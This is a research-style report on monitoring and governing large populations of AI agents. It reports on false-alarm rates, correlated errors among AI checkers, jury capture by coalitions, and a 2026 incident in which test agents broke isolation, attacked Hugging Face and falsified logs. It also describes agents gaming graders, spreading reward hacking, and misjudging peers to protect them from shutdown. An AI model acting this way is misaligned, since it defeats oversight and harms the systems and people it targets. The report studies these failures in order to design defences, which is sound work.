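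Someone must also decide what a central monitor should measure. In a second simulation, the Santander researchers sorted agents' decisions into eight categories, one of them prohibited. One monitor counted prohibited decisions, while another compared the mix of decisions with the mix the institution expected. With the same limit on false alarms, the first gave a median warning of 12 steps before a violation and the second gave 65. However, the researchers had built the simulation so that the mix of permitted decisions shifted before the prohibited ones increased. A monitor that tracks the mix could also miss a harm that leaves it unchanged, such as agents approving the usual number of loans but for different people.

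### A hundred false alarms for each real one

A monitor that covers every run, meaning one agent's attempt at one task, has to examine a huge number of harmless ones. Suppose it checks a million runs a day, of which 100 are harmful. It detects 95% of the harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. The operator receives 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. Checking every alert, at two minutes each, would take more than 40 full-time reviewers.

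In general, if a share p of runs is harmful, and the monitor flags a share d of the harmful runs and f of the harmless ones, then

share of alerts that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. In the example, perfect detection would add only five real alerts a day, and reviewers would still have to find the real alerts among 9,999 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to raise a false alarm on only about one in 10,500 harmless runs.

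Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that people had labelled. With false alarms on 5% of the harmless transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score. They caught around 80% of cases of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. On a million runs a day, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false alerts. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case.

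Even the estimate becomes unreliable when misbehaviour is rare enough. If the monitor in the example had a false-alarm rate of 1.01% instead of 1%, it would raise about 100 more alerts a day, as many as there are harmful runs. The operator would have to know the false-alarm rate extremely precisely to tell whether harm had doubled or the monitor had become slightly worse.

Information from the agents could make the alerts more useful. Suppose trading partners complain about 40 of the 100 harmful runs and 2,000 of the harmless ones, and that complaints and alerts are otherwise unrelated. If the operator reviews only runs with both a complaint and an alert, it has 38 real cases and 20 false ones to examine, which one person could do in two hours. But it would ignore the other 57 real alerts, including most of those for harms that victims don't know about, such as price-fixing, where a central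 monitor is most useful.

### Watching an agent as it works

Preventing a problem also takes more than detecting it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI supervisors on agents that handled refunds, product recalls and damage reports for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as issuing a refund or sending an email, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action with a different one, but it could intervene only once per run.

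Canale and Soulis could return the simulation to exactly the same point, so they could test directly whether an intervention helped. They let the agent finish the task five times after the supervisor's action and five times after the agent's original action, then compared the success rates. They used 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success, and did not tell the supervisors which were which.

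| Supervisor | Failing runs where it intervened | Gain in success rate on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

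The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but often chose an action that didn't save it. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 31 points when it supervised live, and by 45 points when it had the complete record of a run and knew that the run had failed. When supervising live, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. A monitor that is good at diagnosing failures afterwards may therefore be a poor choice for preventing them.

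False-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 32%, which would mean tens or hundreds of thousands of false alarms in a million mostly harmless runs. The sample is too small to estimate the rates precisely, since one false alarm in 25 runs is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 20%. The false alarms did almost no damage in this test because the agents usually completed the task anyway, but a marketplace operator that wrongly blocked a payment might lose someone a sale.

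The test also does not show how the supervisors would cope with an agent that was hiding something, because all of the failures were honest mistakes.

### What people noticed before the Hugging Face attack

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents deliberately broke rules and left extensive records of doing so. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test.

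METR focused on how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. A technical report from OpenAI covers who noticed what before and after the attack of 11 to 13 July.

| Date in 2026 | Who responded or reported it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent was using a message board, and agents had internet access they were not supposed to have |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff, after an automated alert | Agents in a cybersecurity test were using a message board and probing the internal network; staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
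| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders, after a second alert | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service; responders took it offline, and testing resumed on 7 July with new restrictions |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Someone had broken into its systems; the company disclosed this publicly |
| 19 July | OpenAI's staff, after another alert | Internal accounts were behaving unusually, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
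| 20 July | Staff at both companies | Login credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in |

OpenAI's central monitoring therefore produced a relevant alert two weeks before the attack, but oversight failed in judging what the alert meant. One team had seen a message board in May and on-call staff had traced one in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Reviewers who receive a hundred false alarms for each real one have good reason to doubt any one alert, although OpenAI doesn't give this as the explanation.

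The incident also involved two organisations, each with only part of the evidence. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Hugging Face detected the break-in by monitoring its infrastructure for unusual behaviour. But it didn't have the agents' transcripts, and OpenAI didn't have Hugging Face's record of the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Staff made the connection three days later, when they compared the stolen credentials.

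The agents had much better information than either company. Anyone reading the message board on the afternoon of 11 July could have learned about the attack while it was happening, and most of the agents then using the board were taking part. METR found that agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Agents that can see a problem are of little use for oversight if they are also causing it.

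### What it took to read the records

Reconstructing the agents' behaviour afterwards was a large job even with OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The message board's contents came as 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that the investigators had to piece together. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 of computing credits for free and raised the investigators' limit on AI use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

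The credits come to about $300 per transcript. At that rate, an operator would pay around $3 million a day to review the 10,100 daily alerts in the earlier example. Most runs are far shorter than these, so the real cost should be much lower, but the estimate helps explain why reviewers can't examine every alert in depth.

The AI agents that did most of METR's analysis produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed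 if it had.

The records were also incomplete. METR picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one, and concluded that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. Agents may therefore try to alter the logs that a central monitor depends on.

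Another group of OpenAI agents posted their messages in public, but the story still took months to come out. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting on a dormant German wiki for software developers on 24 May 2026. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and removed the posts as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had intervened. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that the agents were mainly sharing answers to a web-search task.

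Reuters reported that the public learned of this only after independent researchers found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Within days, volunteers were finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The moderator had detected the problem within nine days, much sooner than the researchers, but could not have known that the spam came from one company's agents or was part of something larger.

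### Catching errors with a hub or with peers

A central body can also reduce ordinary errors by checking agents' work before anyone else relies on it. Suppose 20 agents each do one part of a job, each makes an error 2% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the job fails 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of the time. If the central body catches and corrects three quarters of the errors, each part is wrong only 0.5% of the time, and the job fails 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, of the time.

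If the hub also introduced errors into 1% of the correct parts, the failure rate would rise to about 26%, and most of the benefit would disappear.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four ways of organising real teams of agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, fixing software and operating a computer through text commands. Across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, they kept the instructions and tools the same and matched the computing budgets. In the unchecked arrangement, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the peer arrangement, agents debated their answers over several rounds. In the hub arrangement, a hub gave out the work and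 checked the results. The hybrid arrangement added some communication between peers to the hub.

One measure of error amplification uses the agents' transcripts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, relative to a baseline of 1 for a single agent.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | none |
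| Unchecked | 17.2 | 37.0% | 58% |
| Peers | 7.8 | 47.7% | 263% |
| Hub | 4.4 | 46.3% | 285% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 515% |

Kim and colleagues found that unchecked agents failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single-agent rate, so an error amplification of 17.2 doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once the analysis accounted for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance. The study gives good reason to think that some checking is better than none, but on average peers completed slightly more tasks than teams with a hub, despite their higher error amplification.

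The hub had an advantage with errors of omission, where an agent fails to use information that the team has already established. The rate was 24.1% among unchecked agents, 11.2% among peers and 8.3% with a hub. A hub that receives everyone's work is well placed to notice what one agent has left out. The hub and the peers did equally well on numerical errors. The hybrid had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for the hub and 3.2% for peers, which supports the worry that mixed designs can add faults of their own.

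The best arrangement also depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question separately, a hub raised the success rate by 81% relative to a single agent, and peers raised it by 75%. In web research, peers improved the result by 9% and the hub hardly changed it. Every team did worse than a single agent at planning, where each step depended on the one before. The largest teams had nine agents, so the results are weak evidence about a marketplace with 1,000 agents.

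Kim and colleagues measured errors that agents made while trying to complete their tasks, not deliberate misconduct. An honest mistake normally leaves evidence in the agent's work, where a hub or a peer can find it. But a cheating agent can choose what to report, so a hub that catches three quarters of honest errors might catch a far smaller share of deliberate ones.

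## Whether the checkers make the same mistakes

A hub or a peer can catch an agent's error only if it doesn't make the same error itself. Suppose three checkers examine every deal in the marketplace, and each misses 10% of the frauds. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of the frauds get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 6 of those 10 percentage points are a shared blind spot, such as a kind of forged shipping document that all three accept. Those frauds, 6% of the total, always get through. Each checker's other 4 points fall among the remaining 94% of frauds, so it misses 4/94 of them, or about 4.3%. If these misses are independent, the share of frauds that gets past all three is

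0.06 + 0.94 × (0.04/0.94)³ ≈ 0.0601.

That is just over 6%, sixty times as many as with independent checkers, although each checker would perform as well as before when tested alone. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot would leave the figure at 6%. Halving the blind spot would reduce it to about 3%, even if each checker still missed 10% overall.

### Why AI checkers tend to agree

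Two AI checkers that run on the same base model are nearly equivalent to a single checker. Models from different companies also have a lot in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines AI systems that write and test software, points out that developers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and use the same test suites. Checkers can also pick up errors from one another by reading each other's verdicts before giving their own.

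*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In another dataset of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

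In both datasets, mistakes overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found more overlap between more accurate models, in a study of 130 models. This is a problem for oversight, because people rely more on AI checkers as models' mistakes become harder to spot.

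### Nine judges worth two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges provide as much information as

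k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

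Some of the pairs were ambiguous, and the majority may have been wrong about a few, but the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Across three datasets, Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. Forecasts show a similar difference between models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

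Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, objects that models mostly fail together because some questions are hard. Across nearly 28,000 questions, he found that models agreed substantially more than chance would predict, but the typical correlation fell to about zero after he adjusted for difficulty. But this kind of adjustment infers difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that misleads every model for the same reason counts as hard. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. The reason models fail together matters little if all the checkers are AI models, because a fraud that is hard for all of them to detect gets past all of them. It matters more for deciding whether a person would do any better.

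Shared errors are much rarer in some subjects than in others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions, but on none of 530 maths problems. It traced four of the six errors to a shared convention or assumption. In one, all four models gave an amount of energy per mole, while the official answer was per gram. Several AI checkers may therefore be quite reliable at checking an invoice's arithmetic but much less reliable at judging whether a report is good.

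### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

Peer review at scientific conferences is closer to that second kind of work, because a reviewer has to notice what is wrong with a long document. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They compared the results with human judgements at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' replies, the discussion among reviewers, and the decision by an area chair, who weighs the reviews.

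Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as human reviewers' scores agreed with each other. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Their combined reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Eight independent reviewers who each noticed only half of the weaknesses would together miss about 0.4%.

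Discussion among the AI reviewers did not correct their shared errors, which persisted through to the area chair's decision. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not match human ratings any better, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Agreement after discussion may therefore look like stronger evidence than the separate verdicts without being more accurate.

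In a separate test, nine AI models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on them. The study also measures agreement with people, who can be wrong, and its main measure of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed. The study provides strong evidence that the panel was much less varied than its size suggests, but weaker evidence that its judgements were worse.

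### One threshold for Germany's solar panels

Many separate devices can also fail together because they follow the same rule. Requirements that Germany introduced in 2005 and 2006 forced generators on the low-voltage network, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 Hz to 50.2 Hz. A rise in frequency means supply exceeds demand, so the rule made sense when the country had very little solar power. By 2012 it had about 31 gigawatts of solar power, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network, according to Michael Döring of the energy consultancy Ecofys.

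On a sunny day, a modest surplus could then have caused a large part of this capacity to switch off at once, creating a severe shortage. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), compares the capacity at risk to 9 to 13 large power stations. The European grid's reserves could replace only 3 gigawatts. In July 2012 the government ordered changes to existing systems, and by August 2014 the programme had covered 200,000 of them (pv magazine, 2014).

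The solution was to make the devices behave differently from one another. According to pv Europe, the older systems now switch off at a range of frequencies, while newer ones gradually reduce their output as the frequency rises. If 20 gigawatts of solar power had 20 different thresholds, the first would disconnect only 1 gigawatt, and the frequency might stop rising before it reached the second.

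The comparison with AI checkers is imperfect. The solar systems detected the problem correctly and all responded at once, while checkers with a shared blind spot all fail to respond. But in both cases, testing one device would not reveal the danger. The owner of one solar system could not have removed the danger either. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) describes how network operators and the solar industry studied the problem together. The government then compelled owners to cooperate. Variety among local devices may therefore need central coordination.

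### Identical agents and a monitor like them

If all the marketplace's buying agents run on one model, adding more of them adds little independent checking. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of MiniMax models. By Kohli's formula, 1,000 copies with a correlation of 0.95 would be equivalent to about 1.05 independent checkers. This estimate is somewhat too low for a marketplace, because the copies in the experiment all judged the same evidence, while buying agents see different deals.

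A shared weakness is also easy to exploit, because a trick that works on one checker is likely to work on the rest. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that asking a language model to rewrite a scientific paper could significantly raise the paper's scores from AI reviewers.

Shared errors can hurt honest participants too. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some were presumably poor candidates whom every firm rightly rejected. But if buying agents share errors in the same way, an honest seller that one agent wrongly distrusts could lose nearly all its customers.

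A central monitor has a similar problem if it runs on the same model it monitors, as many developers' monitors do. Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they supervise. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of other models' answers and found that each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

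Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they do so with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a buying agent accepts 10% of forged invoices, and a monitor tested alone would also accept 10%.

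| Correlation between agent and monitor | Forgeries both accept | Share of the agent's errors the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 (different model families) | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% | 58% |
| 0.95 (copies of one model) | 9.55% | 4.5% |

The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 models, using probes of the models' internal activity. The last correlation is typical of the Qwen3 copies. A monitor that looks 90% reliable on its own could therefore catch fewer than one in twenty of the errors made by an agent running on the same model.

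### Using different models

The benefit of using checkers from different model families is uncertain. With one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind, the rates were 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family. More accurate checkers can help more. In the invoice example, halving both checkers' error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the share of forgeries that both accept from 4.2% to about 2%.

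*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger benefit. The study planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer instead of a different one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using an auditor from another model family did not reduce the number of errors it shared with the judge it was meant to improve on.

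A marketplace operator should therefore measure how often its checkers miss the same frauds, and measure again whenever a model changes. It could plant 500 known frauds among the deals. With three independent checkers that each miss 10%, probably at most one fraud would get past all three, compared with about 30 if the checkers had the 6-point blind spot. But the test covers only the kinds of fraud the operator has thought of.

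### Using checks other than AI

A check that doesn't use a language model is more likely to fail on different cases. Software can compare an invoice with the courier's delivery record, however convincing the forged document is. If this caught half of the frauds in the shared blind spot, the share of frauds getting through would fall from 6% to about 3%. Adding more AI checkers with the same blind spot could not achieve this reduction.

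Goel and colleagues recommend using AI judges together with formal checks, such as tests of logical consistency. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking a model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and a program can detect the contradiction without being given the answer. But a model that rejects the true claim and accepts the false one is consistent, so the program would miss its error.

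People can also provide different judgements, but they have little time, and operators tend to send them the cases that software flags. Software never flags a fraud in a shared blind spot, so people would also need to check a random sample of approved deals. Suppose 1% of the marketplace's 50,000 daily deals are fraudulent and 6% of those get through, which is 30 a day. A reviewer who checks 50 approved deals a day would find one of these frauds about once a month. This is slow, but finding one could reveal the whole blind spot.

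None of these checks helps if they all apply the same faulty rule. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that varied checkers can find where software departs from its specification, but not a mistake in the specification itself. Similarly, the simulated lending agents passed their local check because it tested for the wrong kind of unfairness.

### Hiding verdicts

Checkers could also keep their verdicts hidden until all have decided. This stops one checker's error from influencing the others and preserves disagreements that might prompt someone to investigate. *The Cost Of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten identical agents on difficult questions and found that they did better when each agent corrected its own answers alone than when the agents debated them.

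But hiding verdicts can't make similar checkers independent. Kohli's nine judges worked separately and were still worth only about two independent judges. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

Secrecy also conflicts with reputation systems, which work because agents read one another's reports. One compromise would make each buying agent rate a seller before it can read the other ratings, while new customers could read them all. The marketplace operator could enforce this on its own platform, but it couldn't stop agents from sharing ratings elsewhere or agreeing on false ones in advance.

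## Whether agents police one another, and when a coalition takes over

Agents that agree on false ratings in advance have formed a coalition. Peer checks can stop a coalition only if enough agents stay out of it, object to it, and have some power to act. Google DeepMind has run two experiments that separate agents' willingness to object from their power to act.

### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

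In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Paglieri and colleagues gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. Some were simple and others were unsolved, and a computer could check the proofs. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library, which received every proof that the automatic grader accepted. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that cheats would get no credit.

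According to Clark, the agents honestly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the grader, and over the next 27 minutes they "solved" the other 34, about twice as fast. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
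| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the cheating |

Objectors outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes one agent that audited the library and privately told three others about the fraud. Another confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a report. Others boycotted the work or demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit. Nobody had told them to do any of this. In the donation game, agents punished cheats when they lost nothing by doing so. Here, an agent that stopped proving theorems gave up its own chance of credit, which is some evidence that agents will object even when they lose something by it.

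The objections did not stop the cheating. The agents sent reports to a channel they believed would reach the organisers, but nobody read it during the run. They also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Their warnings could inform other agents, but the cheats kept their credit.

The scoring made matters worse because a problem closed as soon as the grader accepted a proof. Honest agents could work on a problem for a long time and then lose it to an agent that cheated. One agent that saw others cheat without consequence concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Most agents were still working honestly when the problems ran out.

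Cheats learned the method from the shared library, so cutting off communication might have slowed the cheating. But it would also have hidden the fraud, which objectors discovered by reading the same files. Paglieri and colleagues instead recommend shared channels that people and agents can audit, along with graduated sanctions and a way to settle disputes, ideas they take from Ostrom's work on shared resources.

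### Giving the objectors some power

Google DeepMind tested such powers in a follow-up study, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 200 simulations in 37 conditions. The study again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, but most agents ran on the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon. In some conditions, the agents had tools for governing themselves, including juries that decided on sanctions.

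In tests with these tools and no coordinated takeover, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender. They sanctioned no honest agents, and nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. Without the tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. The share was similar in the first experiment (34 of 71, or 48%), so the newer models alone probably don't explain the improvement.

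This is strong evidence that agents can police one another when they can see the offence and have the power to punish it. But both are unusually easy in mathematics. An agent can check whether a suspicious proof is valid, while a jury in the marketplace might have to decide whether a report was worth its price or a late delivery was excusable. The tools would also do little about price-fixing that no single agent can detect.

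Self-government may work less well when agents compete to survive. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents that shared a resource write their own rules, which could include penalties for taking too much, transfers between agents and expulsion. When the resource was abundant, all five agents survived 22.5 percentage points more often if they could write their own rules. The advantage disappeared when there was too little for everyone, and agents sometimes sacrificed one another. Rules that allow expulsion can protect a group from cheats, but they also let a faction remove its rivals.

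### What it takes to capture a jury

In the follow-up experiment, a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over the peer juries and use them to remove honest agents.

A calculation shows why half is a turning point. Suppose the marketplace settles each dispute with a jury of 11 agents, chosen at random, and a simple majority decides. Members of the coalition always vote together, and everyone else judges correctly. If each juror has a probability q of belonging to the coalition, the coalition controls the jury with probability

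P = Σ C(11, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)¹¹⁻ⁱ, for i from 6 to 11,

where C(11, i) is the number of ways to choose i jurors from 11. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a jury of 51.

| Coalition's share of agents | Controls a jury of 11 | Controls a jury of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 30% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| 45% | 37% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 63% | 76% |

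A random jury favours whichever side has more agents, and a larger jury favours it more strongly. In the first DeepMind experiment, 14% of the agents cheated, so a jury would almost certainly have had an honest majority. The objectors could probably have stopped the fraud if the jury had met in time and the unaware agents had understood the evidence.

Even a 7.8% chance of control is dangerous, because a coalition can bring many cases. If it falsely accuses 20 honest agents, it has about an 80% chance of expelling at least one. Each expulsion slightly increases the coalition's share of the remaining agents, and therefore its chance of winning the next case. A penalty for false accusations would discourage this strategy.

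Requiring 9 of 11 votes for an expulsion would reduce the same coalition's chance of having enough seats to expel an agent to about 0.06%. But any three jurors could then protect a guilty agent, and a coalition with 30% of the agents would have at least three seats 69% of the time. The marketplace could use a simple majority for fines and brief suspensions, and require 9 votes only for permanent expulsion. It would rarely expel an honest agent, but could still slow down a dishonest one.

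DeepMind found that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better than peer juries. Coalition members can sit on a peer jury, so the coalition gains seats as it grows. When the jurors are designated officers, or are independent of the agents they judge, a coalition that recruits half the population doesn't automatically get half the votes.

However, a fixed panel is vulnerable to a more targeted attack. If the same 11 officers hear every case, a coalition needs only six of them, whether the market has 100 agents or 100,000, and it can find out in advance which agents to deceive or bribe. Someone also has to appoint the officers, which brings back a central decision. A reasonable compromise is to vet a large pool of possible jurors and draw a new jury from it for every case.

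### How a few cheats can become many

The calculation treats the coalition's size as fixed, but cheating can spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. The researchers planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code.

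Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating reached 26% in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, and 34% in randomly linked ones, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that difference was real. If every agent that cheated also voted with a coalition, one original cheat would have given the coalition about a 4% chance of controlling an 11-member jury in the clustered networks and 13% in the random ones.

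Those figures are pessimistic, because an agent that copies a shortcut may still judge others honestly. The task also matters a great deal, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another problem.

Still, agents sometimes treat their peers' behaviour as permission. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent in the Hugging Face attack that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

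Agents may also protect peers without copying them. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven leading models, and Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that AI managers may assess other agents inaccurately when a bad review could get those agents shut down. That would weaken a police jury made up of AI models, because expulsion has similar consequences to shutdown. But Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports criticism that the results may reflect the experiment's setup more than any general tendency to cooperate.

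Training could make checkers less willing to approve one another's work without examining it. *PROVE* (2026) trains agents to accept a peer's result only after receiving a log of the work that has been verified as complete and unaltered. With the log, an agent gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without it, the agent gets 0 for rejecting the work and loses 1 for accepting it, even if the work is good.

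An agent without evidence therefore does better by rejecting the work, however likely the work is to be correct. Two agents can't both gain by approving each other's work without checking it. But an honest agent also has its work rejected if its log goes missing. The method also requires control over how the agents are trained, which a marketplace operator doesn't have when the agents belong to other companies.

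### Giving several agents the power to prevent harm

A network can also divide up decisions so that no small coalition can cause harm on its own. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, call one version of this peer k-oversight. They count an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point beforehand, it could have prevented the harm whatever the other agents did. A process has peer k-oversight if, for each harm it can produce, at least k agents are responsible.

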